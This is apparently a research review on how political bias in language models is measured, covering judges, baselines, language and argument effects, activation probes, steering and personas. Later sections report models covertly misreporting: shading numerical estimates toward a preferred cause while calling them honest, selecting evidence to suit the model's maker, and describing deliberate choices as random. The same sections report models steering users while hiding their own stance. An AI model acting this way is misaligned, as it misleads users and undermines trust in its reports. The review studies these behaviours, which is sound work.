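Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat the test. The company reported on newer models in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). According to *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*, Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Opus 4.7 scored 95%.

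### Refusals and judges

A refusal can mean that a model is cautious or that it helps only one side. Methods handle refusals so differently that the same behaviour can raise, lower or leave unchanged a model's score. The Political Compass Test can't score them, and the voting-advice method drops unclear answers. IssueBench counts them separately, while OpenAI treats unjustified refusals as bias. A 5% refusal rate could come from refusing both sides equally or only one, so the rate needs to be broken down by side.

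LLM judges are most reliable when they only identify a stance towards a named proposition. In Röttger and colleagues' questionnaire study, GPT-4's labels matched human labels on at least 99% of the written answers. IssueBench's judge often confused "only favourable" answers with "mostly favourable" ones, but almost never mistook support for opposition.

Judging whether a whole text leans left or right is harder, and the errors can favour one side. In a 2025 study, Ceron and colleagues tested two models on news articles that people had labelled. The models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, often calling the rest neutral. Errors like these could make a balanced collection look right-leaning.

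A judge's own leaning might also shift where it places the centre. In Zhang's steering experiments, for example, pushing Llama-2 left made it call more statements conservative. Using several judges helps only if their leanings differ.

Anthropic's judge, a Claude model, agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness on 92% of pairs. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most pairs pass. The six models' average pass rate was about 90%, and two judges that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82%. In a similar test, human raters agreed on 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude's judgments depend more than GPT-5's on whether the two answers are equally substantial and well presented.

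Human ratings show how a model's answers come across to readers. Harrison (2025), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall in which Americans rated the slant of chatbots' answers on contentious topics. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. Prompting models to be more neutral made users trust them more.

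The agreement between the parties suggests that the perceived slant doesn't come only from partisans seeing balanced answers as biased against them, since Democrats would then have perceived a right-leaning slant. But the ratings still measure perception, so a factually correct answer can seem slanted if one party disputes the facts, and a misleading one can seem fair if its tone is calm.

### Unbiased compared with what?

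Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. The instruments implicitly use at least four baselines: national opinion, the midpoint between the parties, equal treatment of both sides, and agreement with the evidence.

Suppose 65% of a country's voters oppose the city-centre charge, and one main party supports it while the other opposes it. Studies consistently find that such charges reduce traffic, but people disagree about whether this is worth the cost. The table compares three possible answers with each baseline. For equal treatment, assume the model gives the same answer to supporters and opponents of the charge.

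| Answer | National opinion | Party midpoint | Equal treatment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It would cut traffic, but I'd vote against it, because it's unfair to people who have to drive." | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "It would cut traffic. Whether that's worth the cost depends on your priorities." | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "Some people think it would cut traffic and others don't. It's impossible to say." | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

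The middle answer does best here, but it still doesn't match national opinion, because most voters have a clear view that the answer doesn't express. A model that opposed the charge in 65% of conversations and supported it in the rest would match the voters exactly, but it would give different users opposite advice.

The midpoint between the parties shifts whenever a party changes its position, and it varies from country to country. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* points out that the midpoint is also a political position itself. The forum discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* raises the same problem about questionnaires, asking whether a model in the exact middle of the political compass would be neutral or biased towards "neoliberal centrism".

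Equal treatment appeals to companies with customers on both sides because it doesn't require them to find a centre. But it can conflict with the evidence. Anthropic's judge checks whether the two answers to a pair of prompts offer similarly strong evidence. If one user asks for research showing that the charge would cut traffic, and another asks for research showing that it wouldn't, an accurate model will give the first user much more evidence. It can pass the test only by overstating the evidence for one side or understating it for the other.

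The evidence baseline works only for the factual part of a dispute. Studies can show how much traffic a congestion charge removes, but they can't settle how much inconvenience to drivers is acceptable. A judge that uses this baseline therefore has to decide which parts of the dispute are about facts and which are about values, and on many contested topics the two sides disagree about that too.

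## What stances do current models express, and how easily do they shift?

OpenAI's models wrote mostly balanced text about Swedish policies in one 2026 test and gave mostly one-sided, left-leaning answers about American policies in another. The tests differed in task, country and baseline, each of which can change the result.

### Writing about Swedish policies

Before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models wrote about 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro. The researchers followed the IssueBench method, using 77 writing tasks translated into Swedish and neutral, positive and negative versions of each prompt, for a total of 148,302 requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the texts on a scale from "only pro" to "only con". The researchers had not finished checking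 its labels against human labels when they published.

The table shows how many proposals had one label on at least half of a model's answers to the neutral prompts.

| Model | Only pro | Mostly pro | Neutral | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 54 |
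| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 48 |

No model wrote mostly against any proposal, but this may reflect the prompts more than the models. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which a cooperative model would answer by arguing for the euro. The scores on two gender proposals suggest the same problem. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed.

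Grok scored −0.46 and 1.92 on the same two proposals, taking the conservative side both times. It also stood out on migration and crime, scoring 1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (the others averaged −0.03) and 1.07 on life sentences for teenagers (the others averaged 0.36). These gaps are more reliable than any single model's score because all six models received the same prompts.

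For 97 of the proposals, the researchers also had answers from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, coded as −2, −1, 1 or 2. They measured the average gap between each model's answers and each party's. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, with gaps of 1.45 to 1.52, but Grok was nearly as close to the centre-right Moderates. After correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

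The models' distances from the Swedish parties are good evidence that they don't favour a particular party in this task, but weak evidence that they favour centrist policies. The research team's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026), describes the models as often ending up near the middle of Swedish politics. As in IssueBench's comparison with US voters, though, the distances can't distinguish a centrist model from one that takes no side. A model that scored 0 on every proposal would look closest to the party with the mildest answers, and all its distances would fall between 1 and 2, as all 48 measured distances do.

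### Short answers to American questions

In the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) tested models on political questions based on research from Sean Westwood's lab at Dartmouth College and from Stanford. The original set had more than two dozen questions, designed to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. The test measured whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

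OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Grok and Gab's Arya, both marketed as conservative alternatives, also leaned left more often than right.

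According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the Post limited answers to 30 words. A model that would cover both sides in an essay may have room for only its first argument at that length. Gemini's results show that both sides can fit, but the test still partly measures which argument a model puts first, and that order wouldn't count against the model in an essay.

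### Replies to politicians' posts

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, rather than on questions written by researchers. Half the posts came from each country's ruling bloc and half from its opposition, and the researchers translated them into English where necessary. Nine models judged each post in five multiple-choice formats, wrote a reply to it and wrote a comment quoting it. The researchers counted a stance only if the formats mostly agreed and none contradicted the others. They compared each bloc with its rival in the same country, so the method doesn't need a worldwide left–right scale.

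Osman and colleagues report results for five countries. GPT-5.6 Luna supported 4% of posts from Russia's ruling party and opposed 17%. It supported 42% of the Russian opposition's posts and opposed 2%. Most models favoured posts by US Democrats and opposed posts by Republicans. In Ukraine and Palestine, all models supported posts from both blocs.

Many of the models' stances failed the consistency filter. For Gemma 3 12B, the multiple-choice answers, the reply and the comment all agreed in only 714 of 2,000 cases. The Israeli model DictaLM never opposed any group, which looks more like a tendency to agree than a political preference.

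The posts from the two blocs also weren't matched by subject or tone. In the US, Luna's most common reasons for support included free speech and affordable prescription drugs, and its reasons for opposition included partisan accusations and anti-immigrant scapegoating. If one party's politicians spent more of their posts attacking opponents, a model that responds negatively to personal attacks would favour the other party, regardless of its stance on either party's policies.

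Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reports on a study by Meta's Oversight Board, which found that chatbots criticised democratic leaders far more readily than authoritarian ones. This finding and the Russian result can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a model can reject a government's claims in a post and still be unlikely to write an attack on its leader.

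### How "left-leaning" and "centrist" can both be right

| Study | Task | Baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Essays, posts and other texts in Swedish | Eight Swedish parties | No significant party preference |
| Schaul | Answers of up to 30 words | Left and right arguments in US politics | Mostly left-leaning, except Gemini |
| Osman and colleagues | Judging and answering politicians' posts | The rival bloc in each country | In the US, closer to Democrats |
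| Debevc and colleagues | The Political Compass Test in 14 languages | The quiz's fixed midpoint | Most models libertarian-left |

Part of the difference comes from where each country's political midpoint lies. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that Sweden is generally to the left of the US on taxes and welfare, so the same answer supporting generous public welfare could be left of the American midpoint and close to the Swedish one. The Political Compass Test has its own midpoint, and Debevc and colleagues see no reason to assume that it matches average opinion in any country today. The test dates from 2001, and its questions have hardly changed since.

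Even within one country or region, the task can affect the stance a model expresses. In neighbouring Denmark, the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for. Unlike a request for an essay on the euro, that question requires a recommendation. Debevc and colleagues also found that having a model write out its reasoning before choosing an option changed its position on the compass.

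An average can also hide strong stances. A model that sided with the left on climate and the right on crime might average out to the middle without ever writing a centrist text. Grok's results in Sweden are a mild example. Its overall distances to the Social Democrats and the Moderates were almost equal, but its answers on migration and gender were clearly on one side.

For chatbot users, a model's result on the relevant issue and task is more useful than an overall label. The tests used different versions of the models, which may explain some of the differences in their results.

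### A preference for existing policies

Some apparent political stances depend on which policy is already in force. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested this with dilemmas on animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. In one version of a dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. In the other version, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it.

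The researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented every dilemma in both forms, collecting 28,800 answers from six chatbots. The chatbots recommended going ahead with a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. If the answers had depended only on costs and benefits, the two rates would have been the same. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers.

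The researchers estimate that a plan's already being in force multiplied the odds of a chatbot recommending it by an average of 7.5. The two overall percentages imply a ratio of only about 4.5:

(0.70 / 0.30) / (0.34 / 0.66) ≈ 4.5

The higher figure presumably comes from comparing versions of the same dilemma, which removes differences between dilemmas.

A chatbot with this preference would defend the city-centre charge in a city that already has one and advise against it in a city that doesn't, so the preference isn't left-wing or right-wing in itself. Researchers who ask only about new proposals, or only about repeals, could mistake it for a political leaning.

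It could also be partly a habit of saying no. In the wind turbine example, the chatbot advised against both introducing the pause and repealing it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an earlier study that found both tendencies in language models. They recommended inaction more often than people did, and they leaned towards "no" even when the question was reworded to reverse what "no" meant. To tell the two tendencies apart, researchers need to ask whether to keep a policy as well as whether to repeal it.

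The Waterloo researchers found no strong sign of the preference when they asked for recipes or advice on home heating.

### The language of the prompt

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, compared the effect of changing the language with the effect of changing the model. They tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, gender equality and public transport. For every combination of model, language and topic, they located a "neutral point" in three steps:

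1. The model writes ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests.
2. Separate programs turn each passage into a list of numbers, and a linear probe learns to tell the passages for the position from those against it.
3. The probe scores the neutral passages, and their average is the neutral point.

The model's own arguments for and against are therefore the baseline. Amayuelas and colleagues don't say which side is left or right, and swapping the sides would only reverse the sign of the scores.

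After correction for random variation, changing the language moved the neutral point by 0.284 score units, while changing the model moved it by 0.085. Even replacing one word of the prompt with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved it by 0.163.

No language leaned the same way on every topic. Language alone explained 1.0% of the total variation in scores, and the combination of language and topic explained 6.4%. The widest gap between two languages was 1.67 units, on democracy. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh's results across languages and topics with a correlation of 0.61. The models shared much of the pattern, so switching to a different company's model would not remove the effect.

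However, 88% of the variation was between passages with the same model, language and topic. The effect of language is clear in averages over many prompts, but a single answer in Thai and one in English could differ for many other reasons.

The shared pattern could also come partly from the translations, because all 11 models received the same single set of translated phrases in each language. The synonym test suggests that word choice alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since a new translation would have to change the scores considerably more than a synonym does. Settling this would require a second, independent translation.

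The neutral point, halfway between a model's arguments for and against a position, can also move while its neutral text stays the same. Suppose a common scale from −10 to 10 measured how strongly a text supports the city-centre charge. In English, a model's arguments for and against the charge score 8 and −8, so the neutral point is 0, and its neutral text also scores 0. In Thai, its arguments score 8 and −4, so the neutral point is 2, and a neutral text that still scores 0 counts as leaning against the charge. This could happen because Amayuelas and colleagues found that the models hedged their arguments against a position more than their arguments for it in every language.

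The side that a shift in stance favours is easier to identify in disputes between countries. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested nine models on 24 mostly geopolitical questions, such as whether Greece or Turkey is justified in the dispute over the Aegean islands. The models tended to support the side whose language the questions were written in. Changing the language shifted stances more than rewording the question or supplying arguments did. One cause could be that the training texts differ between languages, including in how much comes from state media.

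Stances were stable in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and question. Changing the prompt did not alter any model's position on the blockade of Qatar or on whether Palestinians are oppressed. DeepSeek sided with the Chinese government on all five questions about China, while most of the other models opposed it.

Debevc and colleagues found that language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format all strongly affected scores on the Political Compass Test. They interpret the differences between languages as measurement drift, not as evidence that a model reasons from a different culture in each language. This is compatible with the results of Amayuelas and colleagues, who found that the pattern across languages matched measures of cultural values no better than chance.

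### Arguments in the prompt

Chatbots increasingly search the web before they answer, so their answers may depend on the arguments they find. To measure this, *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) gave nine models neutrally worded questions on 107 issues that divide Americans, not all of them political, and made them choose one of two positions. Each model received either no arguments, equal numbers for each side, three for one side and one for the other, or arguments for one side only. People wrote all the arguments, none of which were meant to influence a language model.

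In 222 of 575 model-issue pairs, the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time before seeing any arguments. Arguments still changed every model's stance on many issues. Grok 3 was the most responsive, with a score 39% above the median.

Some stances didn't move, and a few moved in the opposite direction from the arguments. After reading only arguments against banning TikTok, Llama 3.1 8B became 12% more favourable to a ban. Without arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83% of the time. It refused far less often when the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones, so part of the effect of arguments is to make a model take a side.

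A few simple arguments in a prompt can change a model's answers on contested topics. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested five models on 30 political, historical and religious questions, with three to seven one-sentence arguments for one side of each. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the chosen side on one question without the arguments, and on 14 when the prompt listed them in a paragraph. The arguments never increased the number of answers against the side they supported, in any model or format.

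Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, ran a similar test on four older models, using the propositions of the Political Compass Test. On a scale from −2 to 2, a supporting or opposing argument moved the answers by an average of 0.48 to 1.44 points, depending on the model and setting. Answers on whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation were among the easiest to shift. Answers on whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public barely moved.

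Stances didn't always shift in the expected direction. When Kaur put the argument in the same message as the question, arguments against the propositions moved Llama 3.2's average from −0.31 to 0.07, towards agreement. The model may have been responding more to the presence of an argument than to its content.

### Persuasion or deference to the user?

Cisneros-Velarde and Kaur both found that models move towards the arguments they receive. Kaur sees this as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, while Cisneros-Velarde attributes it mainly to the content of the arguments, because replacing them with arguments from other questions usually weakened the effect. For Llama 3.3 70B, agreement fell back from 14 questions to one when the arguments were borrowed from another question of the same type.

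This test shows that relevance usually matters, but it doesn't rule out deference. A model can infer that a user who lists five reasons to oppose the city-centre charge is against it, but can't infer the user's view of the charge from five reasons to oppose an unrelated law. A purely deferential model would therefore also change its answer less after the swap.

Swapping in arguments from other questions also didn't remove the effect in every model. Mistral 7B agreed on 17 of the 30 questions with the relevant arguments and on just as many with arguments from other questions of the same type. Only arguments from a different type of question removed the effect.

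One of Cisneros-Velarde's formats presents the arguments as a dialogue in which the model has already agreed with each one. This introduces another possible cause, because a model could agree with the conclusion to stay consistent with the earlier answers attributed to it, even if the arguments did not persuade it and it was not deferring to the user.

Persuasion and deference make different predictions when the user's view and the argument point in different directions:

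| Prompt about the city-centre charge | If arguments persuade the model | If the model defers to the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user opposes the charge but gives no reasons | No change | Moves against the charge |
| The user gives no view and supplies an article against the charge | Moves against the charge | No change |
| The user supports the charge and supplies an article against it | Moves against the charge | Moves towards the charge |

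MILLSTONE comes closest to the second row, because its questions are neutral and its arguments come from published sources. Its results suggest that models respond to arguments even when the user hasn't expressed a view. But a model might treat a one-sided selection of articles as a hint about what the user wants, and only a test like the one in the third row would directly compare the two explanations.

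Kaur also provides some evidence for persuasion. In a separate experiment with arguments that people had rated for quality, an argument's strength affected how often the models shifted toward its position. Deference alone wouldn't predict this, unless a stronger argument also made the user seem more committed.

Earlier messages in a real conversation can reveal a user's politics, which gives a model more to defer to than these prompts do. Bruinsma and colleagues sent each request in isolation, but Chalmers reports that the team plans to test chatbots that have the user's history.

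## Does a model compute a side of its own that its answers hide?

A model that defers to a user might have picked the other side if the user had expressed no view. Pradhan and colleagues looked for signs of such a preference in the answers of six models and the activations of three. Paired-prompt evaluations like Anthropic's can't detect it because they don't measure which side a model would choose, so a model that sets its preference aside can get the same score as a model that has none.

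### Four ways to ask a question

The researchers used 220 questions: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. Each question came with two opposing one-sentence positions. The researchers put every question to the models in four framings, always in a new conversation:

- **Forced choice:** The model sees both positions and has to come down on one. The position it favours over six attempts is the model's side.
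- **Advocacy:** The user asks for the strongest argument for one position.
- **Hypothetical:** The user has been asked the question, leans towards one position and wants help thinking it through.
- **Advice:** The user has to make the decision personally, leans towards one position and wants the same help.

Two LLM judges scored each answer from −4 (full support for one position) to 4 (full support for the other). The researchers then set the signs so that positive scores always favour the model's side. Each question therefore has two scores in each framing except forced choice. One, s_own, comes from the prompt that names the model's side, and the other, s_other, from the prompt that names the opposite side. They combine into two measures:

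own influence: m = (s_own + s_other) / 2

ask influence: d = (s_own − s_other) / 2

Suppose a model sides with the city-centre charge. Its answer scores 3 when the user leans towards the charge and −1 when the user leans against it. Then m = (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 and d = (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. The user's view moves the answer two points in either direction from a midpoint of 1, which favours the charge.

A model that always sides fully with the user scores 4 and −4, so m = 0 and d = 4. Grok 4.6, by contrast, rejected large-scale cancellation of student debt in two replies, whichever way the user leaned. Both replies scored 4, so m = 4 and d = 0. If a model never takes a side, both measures are zero.

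### Alike as advocates, different as advisers

As advocates, all six models followed the request almost completely (d averaged 3.87 and m was near zero), and Pradhan and colleagues conclude that every model can set its own view aside. But m could hardly have been larger. Scores stop at 4, so the sizes of m and d can't add up to more than 4, and an average d of 3.87 limits the average m to 0.13. The judges also had instructions to ignore the quality and persuasiveness of an argument, so a model could write a strong case for its own side and a weak one for the other while barely changing m.

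The models differed much more when the user wanted help thinking through a question. The table shows their averages for public policy in the hypothetical framing. The forced-choice column shows how strongly each model backed the side it picked, on the same scale up to 4.

| Model | Own influence (m) | Ask influence (d) | Forced choice | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
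| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly argued for the user's side. Grok's own side affected its answers about as much as the user's did, and Sonnet and Muse usually reached no conclusion. In the advice framing, d fell by about half a point on average across all questions, while m stayed about the same.

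The models also pushed their own side least on policy and most on moral dilemmas, so an evaluation limited to politics would miss much of this influence.

Sonnet and Muse looked almost identical as advisers, but when they had to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. Muse never presented a view as its own in 282 policy replies. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Muse conceals strong positions, while the positions Sonnet withholds are mostly weak.

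The forced-choice scores, however, measure how firmly a model words its answer, so training that makes Sonnet cautious as an adviser could also soften its forced choices. Muse's m on policy is too close to zero to distinguish from no influence. Muse withheld its positions, but there is no sign that they tilted its policy replies on average.

### Criticism without disclosure

Pradhan and colleagues also checked whether a model tells users that it has a side. Two LLM classifiers labelled each reply for one-sided criticism of the user's position and for any view the model presented as its own. In the hypothetical framing, the models criticised the user's position in 46% of replies when the user leaned against the model's side, and in 16% when the user shared it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not present any view as its own. Sonnet presented a view as its own in 42% of its critical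 replies, and no other model did so in more than 9%.

The 85% figure overstates how often models conceal a competing view. The two criticism rates imply that about a quarter of the critical replies (16 of every 62) went to users who agreed with the model, so it had no competing view to disclose. The definition of disclosure is also narrow. Grok presented a view as its own in only 1% of its critical replies but gave a verdict in nearly every reply. A user who reads that governments should not cancel student debt can tell which side the answer supports, even without "I think".

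The influence is harder to notice when both users get what looks like a neutral examination of their view. In one example, Sonnet's side was that it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. Sonnet offered to stress-test the view of a user who leaned the other way and described it as "probably too absolute", but offered to sharpen the view of a user who agreed. The two replies scored 2.0 and 1.5 towards Sonnet's side, so m was 1.75.

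Pradhan and colleagues report that the classifiers found disclosure in 99% of the advocacy replies, and offer this as evidence that the classifiers can detect it. But the model had been prompted to write those replies in the first person, as someone who sincerely holds the view. The check therefore shows that the classifiers recognise a first-person opinion, but not that they can tell whether the opinion matches the model's side.

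Models may use partly separate processes to take a side and to tell the user about it. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave small models two documents that supported incompatible answers. The models sometimes answered from one document without mentioning the conflict, even when the prompt asked them to disclose it. In a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, one direction in the activations tracked which document the answer used, and steering along it changed which document the model chose. The signal for disclosing the conflict was weaker, appeared in later layers and responded only partly to steering.

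### Reading the model's side from its activations

Pradhan and colleagues could inspect the activations of only Ministral, Muse and Qwen, whose weights are public. They trained linear probes to predict whether the position in a prompt matched the model's side. They took the labels from the separate forced-choice conversations, and recorded the activations before the model began its reply. No question appeared in both the training and test data.

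The clearest result came from Ministral, the model that followed users' political views most closely. On the policy questions, a probe identified with 0.88 accuracy whether the user's position matched Ministral's side, against a baseline of 0.53. Ministral's activations therefore contained information about a side that its replies mostly didn't show.

Probes trained on one framing also worked on the others, and their directions were similar. Probes trained on four subjects worked on the fifth, although the directions for individual subjects differed. This suggests that the models represent something common to subjects such as student debt and code reviews, but not along a single direction.

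The shared element could be a feature of the positions themselves. If models tend to choose the more cautious or popular position, a probe could succeed by detecting caution or popularity. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of shortcut in a study of which of two tasks a model chose. A probe trained on the model's own activations predicted the choices better than one trained on text representations from a separate model.

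Pradhan and colleagues don't report a comparison of this kind. Another useful test would be to check whether Ministral's activations predict Ministral's choices better than they predict Qwen's on questions where the two models chose opposite sides.

### Does the signal change the advice?

For the steering experiment, the researchers subtracted the average activation when the model disagreed with the prompt's position from the average when it agreed. Unlike Tam's partisan direction, which came from politicians' tweets, this one came from each model's own choices. They then pushed the activations against the model's side:

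h′ = h − y·k·Δ·u

Here *u* is the direction scaled to length one, Δ is the gap between the two averages along it, *k* is the dose, and *y* is 1 if the model agrees with the prompt's position and −1 if it disagrees. Suppose activations average 1 along the direction when the model agrees and 0 when it disagrees. The full dose, *k* = 3, moves an agreeing activation from 1 to −2, far beyond the disagreement average of 0. The half dose, *k* = 1.5, moves it to −0.5. The researchers applied the push at two layers, to every token of the prompt and reply.

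In the hypothetical framing, the full dose moved Qwen's replies from 1.29 points in favour of its own side to 1.76 points against it. Ministral's replies also reversed, while those of Muse, whose side was the hardest to read with a probe, barely moved. About half of Ministral's replies at the full dose were garbled, and the researchers excluded them. The half dose left 96% of its replies usable and moved them in the same direction, so it is better evidence for that model.

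Neither random pushes of the same strength nor ablating the direction reversed the replies. Ablating the direction may have failed because the models hold copies of the signal elsewhere. Or the direction may be only what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle, which can change the answer although the models don't normally rely on it.

The direction might also control agreement in general. When a user disagrees with the model, pushing the activations towards agreement makes the model support the user. A direction for "agree with this" would have the same effect, whatever caused the disagreement. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an axis of this kind, which represents judgments of both what is good and what is true. Intervening on it led models to construct reasons that fit the judgment, even when this reduced accuracy.

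### Why steering left advocacy almost unchanged

The researchers also steered the models while the models were arguing against their own side. Own influence barely changed in Ministral (0.07 to 0.05) and Muse (0.13 to 0.12). Pradhan and colleagues conclude that in every framing a model computes whether it agrees, but that training determines where this computation affects the answer.

The advocacy test is weak evidence for the second part of that conclusion. The push moved the models towards agreeing with the position they had been asked to defend, but they were already defending it almost as strongly as the scale allows. The scores would therefore have stayed the same whether or not the models used the signal.

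Qwen's own influence did rise, from 0.03 to 0.50. Because the researchers steered only one of the two replies to each question, that reply must have moved about 0.94 points towards Qwen's own side, when steering should have moved it the other way. A better test would steer a model towards disagreement while it argues for its own side and check whether the argument weakens.

### Preferences that change factual answers

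Hidden preferences can also affect answers to questions that don't ask for an opinion. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) defines value leakage as a model's values influencing an answer against the user's wishes. The leakage is covert if a user who believes what the model says would think the answer is unbiased.

In one test, models had to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Other prompts reversed the rule. The threshold was the model's median estimate without a bet, so an unbiased model's estimates would favor the good cause half the time. If *p* is the share of estimates that favor the good cause, the bias is 2(p − 0.5).

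Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had biases of about 0.8, meaning roughly 90% of their estimates sent money to the good cause. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16. In one case, an estimate below 40 million from Opus 4.6 would trigger the donation to the good cause. A summary of its reasoning shows the estimate falling in steps from 54 million to 36 million, while the model repeatedly described its figures as honest. Qwen and Gemini models more often stated in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good side.

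A more realistic test shows how a preference can affect the choice of evidence. The user had an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer, and asked only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. One paper Claude Fable 5 cited was about how employees can make their own jobs more meaningful, a finding that makes a dull job seem less of a problem. It cited this paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, but in only 15% when the user already worked at Anthropic. It also described the paper as more supportive of leaving the current job when Anthropic had made the offer.

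The same kind of selection could bias an answer about a contested policy even if every study in it were real and accurately described. But Betley and colleagues didn't test policy questions, and they inferred most of the models' values from the biased answers. A model with a low bias may be good at setting its values aside, or it may not have the preference at all. Betley and colleagues also developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of the models.

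It is unclear why a model would deny a bias it shows. Betley and colleagues suggest that the denial may be an error the model cannot detect, or that training may have punished admissions of bias. The first explanation fits poorly with a test in which models had to choose between two leisure activities at random. In their reasoning, some models deliberately chose the activity they preferred, but in their replies they described the choice as random.

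### What changes when the model plays a partisan?

If a model has a side of its own, that side should persist when the model speaks as someone else. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested a related question in *Persona Perspectives* by giving Llama 3.1 8B a one-sentence instruction to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican.

The researchers collected 9,192 statements based on uncontroversial Wikipedia articles, half of them true and half false. They kept 1,840 for testing and used the rest to develop one set of probes. They trained another set to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, such as telling a supervisor the truth about being sick versus lying about it. Neither set was trained with a persona. The researchers then applied the probes, unchanged, to 360 disputed claims and 300 disputed actions. GPT-5-mini predicted which party's supporters would endorse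 each one.

The probes' outputs changed with the persona. For claims that liberals usually endorse, a linear probe gave a median probability of truth of 86% without a persona, 98% with the liberal persona and well below 50% with the conservative one. For actions that conservatives usually endorse, the median probability of being acceptable was 3% to 21% with the liberal persona and 67% to 97% with the conservative one, depending on whether the classifier was the linear probe or one of two other kinds. Accuracy on ordinary statements mostly stayed high.

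Without a persona, the probes classified most of the liberal positions as true or acceptable, which matched the model's answers. This is an imperfect measure of political lean because some of the disputed claims are about matters of established fact, such as climate change. The moral items avoid that problem, but their labels still depend on a model's predictions about each party.

The personas also changed how the model related politics to good and bad. Without a persona, a word's position on a liberal–conservative axis barely correlated (0.02) with its position on a good–bad axis. With the liberal persona, liberal words tended to be on the good side (0.75), and with the conservative persona, conservative words did (0.79). This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's representations of politics and of good and bad are linked, and that the link depends on whose perspective the model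 has adopted.

Kozlowski and colleagues also found that personas had little effect on ordinary facts, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Sturgeon and colleagues. Sturgeon and colleagues tested settled falsehoods, such as outdated scientific beliefs, and their role-play prompts barely changed a model's internal signals of truth. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) similarly reports that claims relevant to a conversation can switch from being represented as true to false, while the representation of general information mostly stays the same.

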